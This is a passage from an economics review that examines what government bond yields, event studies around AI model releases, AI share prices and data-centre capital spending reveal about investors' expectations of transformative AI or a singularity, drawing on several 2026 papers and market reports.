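One model treats a bond as a missed chance to own the machines, and the other treats it as protection against them. The second seems closer to how people talk about government bonds, but it depends on limits to borrowing. If people who expect to be rich could borrow freely against their future gains, they would borrow from the worried workers, and rates would rise. Andrews and Farboodi class this model among those with incomplete markets, in which people cannot trade away every risk. That is realistic, because few banks would lend against a fortune that depends on a singularity. Whether yields rise or fall depends on how much the limits on borrowing hold rates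 down.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, also finds that AI can lower interest rates, but more slowly and even if nobody fears it. AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income than workers do, and their saving gradually lowers the rate.

### Which yields would be informative

By 31 March 2026, when Halperin recorded an interview for the Mercatus Center (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026), the thirty-year real rate had reached 2.75 percent, the highest in twenty or twenty-five years. He still thought investors were not predicting 30 percent growth with any confidence within the next five or ten years, and perhaps not within twenty. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and said technology companies were probably also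 raising rates by borrowing heavily to build data centres.

One way to interpret a rate of 2.75 percent is to calculate what it would be if nobody expected a singularity. The bond formula gives this hypothetical rate for each credence in a singularity, assuming that a singularity would make money worthless.

| What investors believe | Share of the yield due to the singularity | Yield without it |
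|---|---|---|
| 50% within 5 years, same yearly risk after | 13.9 points | −11.1% |
| 50% within 10 years, same yearly risk after | 6.9 points | −4.2% |
| 50% within 30 years | 2.3 points | 0.4% |
| 20% within 30 years | 0.7 points | 2.0% |
| 5% within 30 years | 0.2 points | 2.6% |

If the assumption is right, investors as a group cannot hold either of the top two beliefs, because nobody would expect a thirty-year real rate of −4 percent, let alone −11, in an ordinary economy. The other three beliefs are possible. The rate was −0.4 percent at the start of 2022 and averaged 0.7 percent over that year, so a normal rate of 0.4 percent is quite plausible. The March 2026 yield is therefore as compatible with even odds of a singularity by 2056 as it is with no chance of one.

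Halperin said that growth of 5 percent a year would be astounding but would also be hard to detect from interest rates. With γ between 0.5 and 1, three extra points of growth would raise the rate by 1.5 to 3 points, but by his estimate long-term rates have already risen by about 3.5 points since the depths of the pandemic for other reasons. The extra point of growth that the surveyed economists expect from rapid AI progress would raise the rate by a point or less.

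A thirty-year real rate above 5 percent would be much more informative. If the normal rate is between 0 and 3 percent, a rate of 5 percent would correspond to a credence of between 45 and 78 percent, provided nothing else had raised the rate. Fear of a government default or a very large investment boom could also produce such a rate. Data on household saving would help distinguish these causes. Chow and colleagues argue that rates rise because people who expect riches or extinction save less. If households saved more as rates rose, a better explanation would be competition for capital, as in Maresca's first model, or simply the attraction of high interest.

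Low rates are harder to interpret, because they count against an early singularity only if the people who set bond prices expect money to be worth less to them afterwards. That assumption is safe for a forecaster who mainly worries about extinction, and fair for one who expects broadly shared abundance without many new things to buy. But if a forecaster expects AI to enrich the owners of capital and impoverish everyone else, low rates give her no reason to move her dates later, because Maresca's second model predicts a real rate near zero in that case.

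## What bond yields have done: AI model releases and the rise of 2026

The level of a long-term interest rate reflects everything investors expect, so the part due to AI is hard to isolate. A change in yields around AI news is easier to interpret. Investors who take transformative AI seriously should change what they will pay for government bonds when a new model turns out better or worse than they expected. Andrews and Farboodi looked for such changes in the United States and found that yields fell around the release of new models. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument implies that yields should have risen if investors thought better models brought a boom or a catastrophe closer.

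Bond yields rose in 2026 to their highest levels in over twenty years, and many investors attributed at least part of the rise to AI.

### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi collected 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these companies because their models most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. They tracked bond yields from six weeks before each release to six weeks after. On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities and stayed down for about six weeks after the release.

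More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of the twelve-week windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all releases within six weeks of it. In this regression, yields begin to fall ten to fifteen trading days before a release. The news may leak, since outsiders often see a model early. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

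Thirty dates is a small sample, and yields move for many other reasons. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the calculation 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from the same calendar years, to see how often chance would produce so large a change. In another test, they kept the real dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test allows for one company's release prompting another's, but it leaves out the releases after early July 2025. The table gives the p-values, corrected for testing many maturities at once. Each p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect.

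| Releases | Random dates, three weeks either side | Random dates, six weeks either side | Shifted yields, three weeks either side | Shifted yields, six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which AGI seemed nearer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which AGI seemed further off | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fall across all 30 releases is significant at the usual 0.05 level in only one of the four tests. The evidence for a fall over the shorter window is fairly good, but the result for the longer one could easily be chance.

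The evidence is better for releases that brought good news about AI's progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved earlier or later around them. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and changed little around the other 13. In the shorter window, larger moves in the Metaculus date also went with larger moves in yields, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. In the longer window the correlation was only 0.22, which could be chance.

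Some of the releases coincided with other news. GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which alone could have lowered yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields still fell around the good-news releases when they left out any one, two or three dates, although the result was not always statistically significant. The fall in long-term yields also remained significant after they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

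### Less growth, less danger or safer debt

Andrews and Farboodi used TIPS yields to calculate real interest rates for the second decade after each AI model release, by which time AI might be affecting growth. Around an average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. To interpret the fall, they begin with a simple model in which one typical investor represents everyone.

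The formula from the previous section, r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v, allows three explanations. Investors may expect less growth (g), see a lower yearly chance of an event that makes money useless (δ), or be less certain about growth (v). Uncertainty about long-run growth would lower rates more the further ahead one looks, and Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern. That leaves

γ × (change in expected growth) + (change in δ) = −0.098 points.

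If γ is 2 and growth explains the whole fall in yields, investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points per release. If δ explains all of it, they lowered their estimate of δ, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points per release.

These figures are hard to believe when added up. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, so investors who began by expecting the usual 1.9 percent would now expect about 0.4 percent. The other explanation requires the yearly probability of an extreme outcome to have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least 2.93 percent before ChatGPT. Few investors in 2022 can have believed that, since it comes to a 45 percent chance over twenty years.

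Some direct evidence also suggests that changes in δ do not fully explain how yields moved around the releases. An ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should not affect their relative price. But ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS, so investors may also have lowered their inflation forecasts.

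Other models can explain lower yields without lower growth. In Maresca's second model and in Caballero's, unequal gains from AI increase the demand for safe bonds or the supply of savings.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue instead that good news about AI makes government debt safer. The government ultimately repays bondholders from the taxes left after its other spending. By Congressional Budget Office rules of thumb, productivity growth that was 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, by only $43 billion. Faster growth would therefore mostly benefit bondholders. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of the government's $32 trillion of debt by $1.3 trillion.

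They give the resulting fall in yields as about 70 basis points in one passage and 101 in another. Either figure is much larger than the fall in an earlier sample of 17 releases, where the ten-year yield fell nine basis points over fifteen days. By their figures, investors would only have to raise their growth forecasts by about 0.01 points per release to produce a nine-basis-point fall. The simple model would require investors to lower their forecasts instead, and by much more.

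Their explanation depends on what Congress does with the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, even though five-year yields fell. Bondholders may worry more about inflation than default, because the United States borrows in its own currency. But less fear of inflation would not explain why yields on inflation-indexed TIPS fell too.

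None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise when the Metaculus date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were good news in other ways. The probability that Metaculus users gave to human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these 13 releases and 1.3 points around the others. If investors care more about whether powerful AI arrives than about when, both groups of releases were good news. Most of these changes, however, happened in 2022 and 2023, before the probability got so close to 100 percent that it could hardly rise.

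### The opposite result for open models

Nearly all the models in this sample are closed, meaning only the company that built them can run or modify them. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Björkegren (2026) repeated the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* with 24 closed and 23 open models, following yields for three weeks on either side of each release.

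Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. TIPS yields moved in the same directions but by less, falling by 7 to 10 basis points and rising by 7 to 9. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect on yields was close to zero. This makes it much less likely that investors' growth forecasts have fallen slightly with every advance in AI.

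AI's capabilities alone don't easily explain why the licence matters so much to investors. Open models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved after releases of stronger and weaker models, or of Chinese and other open models. The licence may matter because it affects who benefits. A closed model may mainly enrich its owner, while an open one lets many firms share the gains. If so, yields could fall after closed releases for the reason in Maresca's second model, and rise after open releases because more people expect to be richer. Björkegren also suggests that open models may lead more companies to invest and to borrow money to do so.

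The rise around open releases is less certain than the difference between open and closed releases. The rise has p-values from 0.04 to 0.08 and is harder to distinguish from the general trend once Björkegren controls for other news. The difference has a p-value below 0.01. However, he also compared the releases in several other ways, and the more ways one divides a few dozen events, the more likely one of them is to produce a striking difference by chance.

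His results also conflict with those of Andrews and Farboodi, because he found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less significant. In both studies yields fell around closed releases, but the results differ on whether faster progress towards AGI was the reason.

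### Real yields in 2026

Yields in general were rising while economists tried to explain these falls. The US Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2025) put the real yield on ten-year TIPS at 1.843 percent on 20 November 2025. By 19 November 2026 it was 2.903 percent, the highest at an auction of that maturity since July 2002, according to AktienCheck's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

The investment writer David Enna covered the auctions in between. *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (Enna, 2026) describes weak demand in July. *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) reports the highest thirty-year real yield at auction since October 2001. The yield might have passed 3 percent if Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had not announced the day before that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds. The announcement briefly lowered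 thirty-year yields by about nine basis points, roughly as much as an average AI release does.

| Auction | 5-year TIPS | 10-year TIPS | 30-year TIPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | | 1.843% | | US Treasury |
| 22 January 2026 | | 1.940% | | US Treasury |
| 19 February | | | 2.473% | US Treasury |
| 19 March | | 1.896% | | US Treasury |
| 23 April | 1.367% | | | US Treasury |
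| 21 May | | 2.169% | | US Treasury |
| 18 June | 1.955% | | | US Treasury |
| 23 July | | 2.438% | | Enna |
| 20 August | | | 2.973% | Enna |
| September | | 2.653% | | AktienCheck |
| 19 November | | 2.903% | | AktienCheck |

Higher expected inflation does not explain the rise. The yield on an ordinary ten-year Treasury note was 4.217 percent at the 11 March auction, 4.538 percent at the 10 June auction, and 5.05 percent when the November TIPS auction closed. It rose by about 0.8 percentage points from March to November, while the ten-year real yield rose by 1.0. The difference between the two yields, called breakeven inflation, is roughly the average inflation that investors expect. In November it was 2.15 percent, the lowest at a ten-year TIPS auction since January 2021, even though consumer prices had risen by 3.8 percent in the year to October.

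The auctions also show roughly which future years the higher rates apply to, because a bond's yield is approximately the average of the rates for each year until it matures. The five-year real yield rose by 0.6 percentage points between April and June. If we estimate the ten-year yield on those dates from the auctions before and after them, the average rate for years six to ten stayed at around 2.7 percent. So almost all of the rise that spring was in rates for the next five years.

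Between February and August, however, distant rates rose too. By the same method, the average real rate for years 11 to 30 went from about 2.7 to 3.2 percent. Federal Reserve policy over the next few years should have little effect on rates that far ahead, so investors must also have changed their minds about something more lasting.

### Four explanations for the rise

In June, PIMCO, one of the largest managers of bond funds, attributed the rise mainly to expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates. It concluded that the role of AI companies' borrowing "appears overstated" (republished in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The auctions from April to June support this view, and in November investors still expected the Fed to raise rates at its December meeting. But this explanation partly overlaps with AI, because spending on data centres can itself lead the Fed to raise rates.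 The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, told Congress that the boom in AI investment was a major source of price pressure, according to Financial Express.

Supporters of the borrowing explanation point to how quickly large technology companies have taken on debt. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. These bonds compete with Treasuries for pension funds' and insurers' money. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, add that when AI companies borrow from private lenders at floating rates, they use swaps to convert the debt to fixed rates, which also adds to the supply of long-term debt. Lloyds Bank, in a note quoted by Pound Sterling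 Live, found that the extra interest technology companies pay on longer-term bonds tends to move before distant real interest rates do. This suggests that their borrowing influences government yields, though both could be reacting to the same news at different speeds.

This effect may be limited. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that technology companies now pay noticeably more to borrow than the government does, so investors are less likely to treat their bonds as a substitute for Treasuries. PIMCO found that, excluding technology companies, the share of new corporate bonds with thirty-year maturities was the lowest in several years. AI companies may have partly displaced other corporate borrowers instead of adding to the total. Even at the pace of early 2026, they would sell about $350 billion of bonds in a year, less than a fifth of the $1.9 trillion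 federal deficit.

Robin Brooks, an economist who writes about government debt, attributes the rise mainly to the deficit. Lustig (2026) gives this some support in *America's Risky Debt*, arguing that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries and sell them on bad budget news. But the deficit was already large before yields rose, so it explains the rise only if investors became more worried about it during the year. Merrill's strategists, quoted by Financial Express, also note that US debt rose sharply between 2007 and 2020 while the ten-year yield fell from about 5 percent to below 1 percent.

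The explanation most relevant to the singularity is that investors expect AI to raise growth. In Yasmin (2026), *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank says this possibility gets too little attention. Jonathan Hill of Barclays, quoted in Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*, thinks rising real yields with steady inflation expectations fit an AI boom that increases demand for capital now and productivity later. Heavier government borrowing, which Hill considers another cause, would also fit this pattern.

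### How much of the rise is due to AI

Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about one-fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to Financial Express. They attribute about 70 percent of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity and growth, and about 25 percent to AI companies' borrowing. They consider inflation and public deficits the most important causes of the overall rise.

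Applying these shares to the ten-year real yield gives a sense of scale, although ING did not estimate them for that yield or period. The yield rose by 1.06 points between the auctions of November 2025 and November 2026. AI would account for about 0.21 points, with 0.15 from hopes of growth, 0.05 from borrowing and a small remainder. With γ between 0.5 and 1, a rise of 0.15 points in the real interest rate corresponds to 0.15 to 0.3 points of extra annual growth. That is similar to the 0.3 points of extra productivity growth that Wynne and Derr considered reasonable, and far below explosive growth.

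Others give AI a much larger role. According to an October report, Christian Stracke, PIMCO's president, said that AI companies' demand for capital, not inflation, had driven yields higher. Four months earlier, PIMCO's own analysts had called the effect of that borrowing overstated. Bond sales continued in the meantime, so the evidence may have changed, but people with access to the same data weigh it very differently.

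If the bond formula from the previous section applies, and fear or hope of a singularity caused the entire half-point rise in the thirty-year real yield between February and August, then the probability investors give to a singularity within thirty years would have risen from zero to 14 percent. If a singularity explains only the part of the rise that ING attributes to hopes for growth, the probability would have risen from zero to 2 percent. Even 2 percent may be too high, because most of those hopes are probably for ordinary productivity gains.

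### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the week of the midterm elections in November, as investors worried about tighter regulation and fewer permits for data centres. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) treats the sell-off as a natural experiment. Brooks reasons that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have fallen along with the shares.

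Brooks looked at the ten-year rate starting ten years from now, which depends little on what the Fed does in the near term. It did not fall that week, although the two-year and ten-year yields did. He also compared the market's reaction to Friday's employment report with past reactions. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, against a forecast of 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by five basis points. Brooks thinks it would have risen less if investors believed that American growth depended on AI, because they would then have reacted less than average to the report. He concludes that deficits, not AI, are behind the rise in long-term yields.

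The test counts against any claim that AI is the main cause, but it cannot rule out a contribution as small as ING's estimate. If AI had added about 20 basis points to long-term yields and the sell-off had lowered investors' expectations for AI by a quarter, yields would have fallen by only five basis points, as much as a single employment report moved the two-year yield.

Share prices can also fall without investors lowering their growth forecasts. For example, regulation could reduce AI companies' profits without much affecting how productive AI eventually makes everyone else. Some investors who sell shares in a panic buy government bonds, which lowers yields whatever caused the panic. The fall in shorter-term yields is therefore not clear evidence about AI either.

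Brooks attributes the rise in yields to government deficits partly by a process of elimination. But if a distant interest rate did not respond to the fall in AI shares, the reason could equally well be fear of public debt, the end of central bank bond buying, or strong growth unrelated to AI. He also argues more directly that companies as a whole are running much smaller deficits than during the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards.

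### Lower after releases, higher over the year

Yields fall around AI releases, even though AI is also blamed for their overall rise. In another analysis, PIMCO measured both movements with the same interest rate, the five-year real rate starting five years from now. This rate rose by about 100 basis points from January 2023 to the first half of 2026. But it fell by a total of about 100 basis points on the 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model, so it must have risen by about 200 over the remaining days.

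The rate therefore fell by an average of 2.3 basis points on release days and rose by an average of about a quarter of a basis point on other days. We can't tell from the release days whether AI also contributed to the 200 points.

AI could have raised yields in 2026 if different kinds of AI news move them in different directions. When a new model is released, investors mostly learn what machines can do. Some may then fear for their jobs and save more, as PIMCO suggests, which would lower yields. On other days they learn that a technology company will spend another $50 billion on data centres and borrow part of it. That spending raises the demand for capital and should raise yields. One could reasonably believe that both things happen and that the demand for capital has had the larger effect.

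Kung and colleagues' theory also allows for both movements, but in it AI only lowers yields. If investors have become more worried about public debt, yields rise over the year, while each sign that AI will bring in more tax revenue lowers them a little. On this theory, yields would be even higher without AI. The theory also fits Lustig's other work on the declining premium for safe Treasuries, but that work isn't independent confirmation because he helped develop both arguments.

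AI could also affect yields gradually. Two Barclays economists quoted by Reuters, Christian Keller and Akash Utsav, expect automation to shift income from workers to owners of capital, which may weaken demand and hold yields down. They also expect the need for electricity and raw materials to add to inflation in the long run, which would push yields up. Neither change would happen on a particular day, so an event study would miss both.

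The simplest possibility is that AI lowers yields a little or not at all, and the rise has other causes. Investors may also have begun to react differently to new models since Andrews and Farboodi's sample ended in December 2025, before most of the rise in the table.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation for the rise in yields implies something else that we can check.

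| Main cause | What else we should see | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth from AI | Distant real rates rise in many countries, and households save less | Real yields in the US, Britain and Germany have reached their highest in over a decade |
| Borrowing by AI companies | Yields rise when these companies announce new spending or sell bonds | Lloyds finds that their borrowing costs tend to move before distant real rates |
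| Interest-rate policy | Real rates for the next few years rise more than distant ones | True from April to June 2026, but distant rates also rose between February and August |
| Public deficits | Yields jump on bad budget news, and Treasuries lose their premium over other safe assets | Lustig describes both |

Higher real yields in other countries fit more than one of these explanations. If investors expected AI to raise growth everywhere, they would want to save less everywhere, which would raise yields. But Robertson also reports deficits of about 5 percent of output in France and 4 percent in Britain, and quotes a fund manager who thinks defence, energy and infrastructure matter more than AI for European yields. A country with a small deficit and few AI companies would make a better test, because only expected growth or higher yields in world capital markets could have raised its real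 yields.

The gap between Treasury yields and the fixed rates in swap contracts is also ambiguous. It might widen because investors trust the government less, but De Vere and colleagues see its recent movements as a sign of the long-term debt that finances data centres.

Household saving would be more informative. If the bond market has begun to price in a singularity, saving should fall in more than one country as real yields rise. Borrowing by AI companies or governments could also raise yields, but it gives people no reason to save less.

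Economists could also extend the event study to 2026 releases and add other AI news, such as spending plans, large bond sales and new regulations. If yields fell after releases but rose after spending plans, AI would be moving them in both directions. If yields responded only to news about the budget and the Fed, investors' views on AI would have had little to do with the rise. The study would need to separate open from closed models, since Björkegren's results suggest that averaging over all AI news can hide opposite reactions.

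## What AI share prices and capital spending imply

A government bond pays the same amount whether or not AI transforms the economy, but a share in an AI company could pay far more if it does. Share prices should therefore respond more strongly than bond yields to investors' beliefs about AI. But a high share price does not mean investors think a singularity is likely.

To value a share, an investor can list the possible futures and multiply three numbers for each one: its probability, what the share would pay, and how much she would value a dollar. The price she is willing to pay is the total:

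price = sum of (probability × value of a dollar × payoff).

Suppose a share will pay $50 in an ordinary future, and ignore interest. All three sets of beliefs below give a price of $100.

| Chance of a singularity | Value of a dollar after it | Share's payoff after it | Part of the price due to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.10 | $1,500 | $75.00 |
| 10% | $1 | $550 | $55.00 |
| 1% | $10 | $505 | $50.50 |

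An investor who thinks a singularity is impossible would still pay $100 for an AI share if she expected an ordinary payoff of $100. To get the probability of a singularity from the share price, we need to know what profits investors expect and whether they expect to be rich or poor when those profits arrive.

### What the spending would have to earn

Five American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, account for most spending on AI data centres. Their capital spending rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in 2025. Forecasts available in May 2026 put it at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and that their managers must therefore expect this growth. The paper then calculates how much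 more productive AI must become for the spending to break even.

They assume that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year. The $155 billion that the companies spent in 2022 would then be just enough to maintain a capital stock of $620 billion. In their model, the most profitable capital stock is proportional to AI's productivity, so if productivity rises by a factor of B, companies will want a stock of $620 billion × B. Between 2024 and 2027 they must replace the first year's losses (155, in billions of dollars), expand the stock to its new level (620 × B − 620), and replace three years of losses on the larger stock (3 × 155 × B). The total is 1,085 × B − 465. Actual and projected spending over those years comes to $2,452 billion, which makes B about 2.7.

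The AI sector produced about 3 percent of US output before this boom, so a rise to 2.7 times that level adds about 5 percent to GDP. Wachter and Wachter also allow for another boom of the same size in 2029 and one more in 2030, each with a 50 percent probability.

| Their name for the path | Further booms | Assumed probability | AI productivity, compared with before 2024 | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
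|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 58% | 39% |

The mean gain is 26 percent, and more than half of it comes from the path labeled a singularity. On that path, AI adds about eight percentage points to annual growth. This is far more than the surveyed economists expected even from rapid AI progress, but far less than explosive growth of 30 percent a year.

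Wachter and Wachter chose a 50 percent chance for each boom because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they cite the wide spread of AI forecasts in support. The table therefore doesn't show that companies give a singularity a 25 percent chance. Wachter and Wachter attribute all spending up to 2027 to the first boom, so the spending data support only the gain of 5 percent.

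Even that gain depends on assuming that the first boom has already happened. Under their investment formula, companies would want the same capital stock if productivity had not risen at all but had a 50 percent chance of jumping 4.9-fold the next year, or a 10 percent chance of jumping 33-fold. Like a share price, capital spending could therefore reflect either a likely modest gain or an unlikely enormous one.

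Wachter and Wachter base their forecast for the years after 2030 on share prices. In May 2026, the dividends of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06 percent of its price. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year indefinitely. In their model, each boom raises AI productivity by about 170 percent, so a 4 percent chance of a boom each year gives roughly that growth rate. In their simulations, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050 on the moderate path, with an 80 percent range of 5 to 58 percent. On the singularity path, the average is 231 percent and the range is 58 to 440 percent.

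The 4 percent estimate is rough because it is based on all future dividend growth coming from AI and excludes the money companies return to shareholders by buying back shares. If ordinary growth accounted for two of the seven percentage points, the yearly chance of a boom would fall to 3 percent.

### AI shares as insurance

People in Wachter and Wachter's model are richer after a boom. If γ is 3 and AI has come to dominate the economy, an extra dollar is worth about as much to them as 14 cents was before the boom. Shares therefore pay most when people need the money least, so investors want about three percentage points more in yearly returns for holding them.

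*Hedging the Singularity* (Andrew Chen, 2026) assumes that a singularity would move income from ordinary households to the owners of private AI companies. Households would like to own those companies too, but they can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. In the model, publicly traded AI shares are the best available insurance against this loss, so households pay more for them than expected profits alone would justify.

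Consider a worker who sees a 98 percent chance of an ordinary future and a 2 percent chance of a singularity that halves his spending. An AI share will pay $100 in the ordinary future and $1,000 after a singularity. If γ is 4, the value Chen uses, halving his spending makes an extra dollar worth 2⁴, or 16, times as much to him. Ignoring interest, he will pay

0.98 × $100 + 0.02 × 16 × $1,000 = $418.

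More than three-quarters of that price comes from an event he considers 2 percent likely. An observer who assumed he valued a dollar equally in both futures would conclude that he thought a singularity 35 percent likely. If he instead expected a singularity to double his spending, a dollar would be worth only a sixteenth as much to him after it, and he would pay $99, slightly less than if he thought a singularity impossible.

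AI generated nearly all of Chen's paper. Chen wrote the preface and most of one appendix, gave AI agents an outline and tests, and corrected a few errors by hand. He warns that one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. The share valuations don't depend on that proposition, and the equations produce the published figures.

In his main example, a singularity raises total output by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it, so the household's spending falls by 25 percent. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent. The table gives share prices as multiples of yearly dividends, assuming no risk of extinction.

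| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance within 30 years | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 14% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

A 1 percent yearly chance is therefore enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others. As rough support, Chen notes that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. He acknowledges that faster profit growth explains part of the difference, and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

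The result is very sensitive to how bad a singularity would be. If output rose tenfold while the household's spending halved, the price of AI shares in the model would be infinite even if the yearly chance of a singularity were 0.5 percent.

Chen's parameters also imply an unrealistically high interest rate. With impatience of 4 percent, growth of 2 percent and a γ of 4, the Ramsey rule gives a safe real rate of about 12 percent, roughly four times the actual rate. Such a high rate keeps all share prices in the model low, while the S&P 500 trades at about 94 times its dividends. The model may therefore help explain why AI shares cost more than others, but not why the whole market is priced so high. A 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity lowers the model's safe rate by more than two percentage points, because bonds also serve as insurance, as in Maresca's second model.

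### Profits and competition

Ordinary profits could explain much of the price of some AI companies. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) puts the value of the chip designer Nvidia at about $4.5 trillion in March 2026. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Nvidia's revenue for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year as $81.6 billion. If half of that were profit and the pace continued for a year, the company would be worth about 28 times its annual profit. For an investor who receives all the profit and requires a return of 8 percent, that price would be justified if profit grew 4.4 percent a year indefinitely. That is a lot to expect from such a large company, but it does not require a singularity.

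Nvidia's profits depend on other companies continuing to build data centres, and those companies have not yet earned back what they spent. Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, AI capital of about $1.67 trillion must earn 25 percent a year to replace worn-out and obsolete equipment and another 15 percent for investors. That comes to about $670 billion a year, before the cost of electricity and staff. If the equipment lasted six years instead of four, the figure would fall to $530 billion. In early 2026, Microsoft's annual revenue from AI was running at $37 billion, more than double the rate a year earlier.

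Companies may also be spending too much because each hopes to beat the others. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 analysis by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who found that companies in a winner-take-all race together invest more than is worthwhile. If the five companies are building for one and a half times the demand that will exist, the productivity boom is 1.8-fold instead of 2.7-fold, and the extra GDP is about 2.5 percent instead of 5.

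In response, Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This shows that every company is spending heavily compared with its own past, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the five companies can't all be the only survivor.

Competition also affects who keeps the gains. If rival companies offer similar AI services, prices may fall until most of the benefit goes to customers. AI could then transform the economy while shareholders in those companies earn only ordinary returns. A monopolist, by contrast, might build less to keep prices high, and its spending would then understate what AI can do.

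### Looking for a bubble

An asset is in a bubble if buyers pay more than its future profits can justify because they expect to resell it at a higher price. Wang and Chen compare the main ways of detecting bubbles.

| Method | Evidence for a bubble | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating future profits | The price is far above their present value | Small changes in assumed margins or equipment life can change the answer |
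| Testing for explosive prices | Prices rise faster the higher they get | A new technology can make profits do the same |
| Fitting a crash pattern | Growth keeps accelerating, with ever quicker swings | The fit is unstable and can give false alarms |
| Measuring hype | Publicity and share sales grow faster than profits | Publicity may reflect real news |
| Checking payback | Customers don't pay enough to cover the investment | How long the equipment lasts and how much customers use it are uncertain |

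They rely on published evidence and do not apply these methods to new data. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in private AI model developers, software firms with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. Actual revenue gives more support to the share prices of profitable chip and computing-power suppliers, though these prices may still be too high.

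In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the standard test for explosive prices on simulated markets in which a new technology temporarily raised dividend growth and no bubble existed. The test wrongly found a bubble in 93 to 100 percent of the simulations, depending on the price measure. They then removed the part of actual share prices that productivity, investment in information technology and patents could explain, and tested the rest. They still found a bubble in the Nasdaq index from December 1999 to March 2000, but none in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025.

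This is weaker evidence against a bubble than it may seem, because high share prices can lead companies to buy computers and file patents. The adjustment may therefore remove part of a bubble along with the effects of real progress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found signs of explosive prices in Tesla and Apple shares that their technology measures could not explain.

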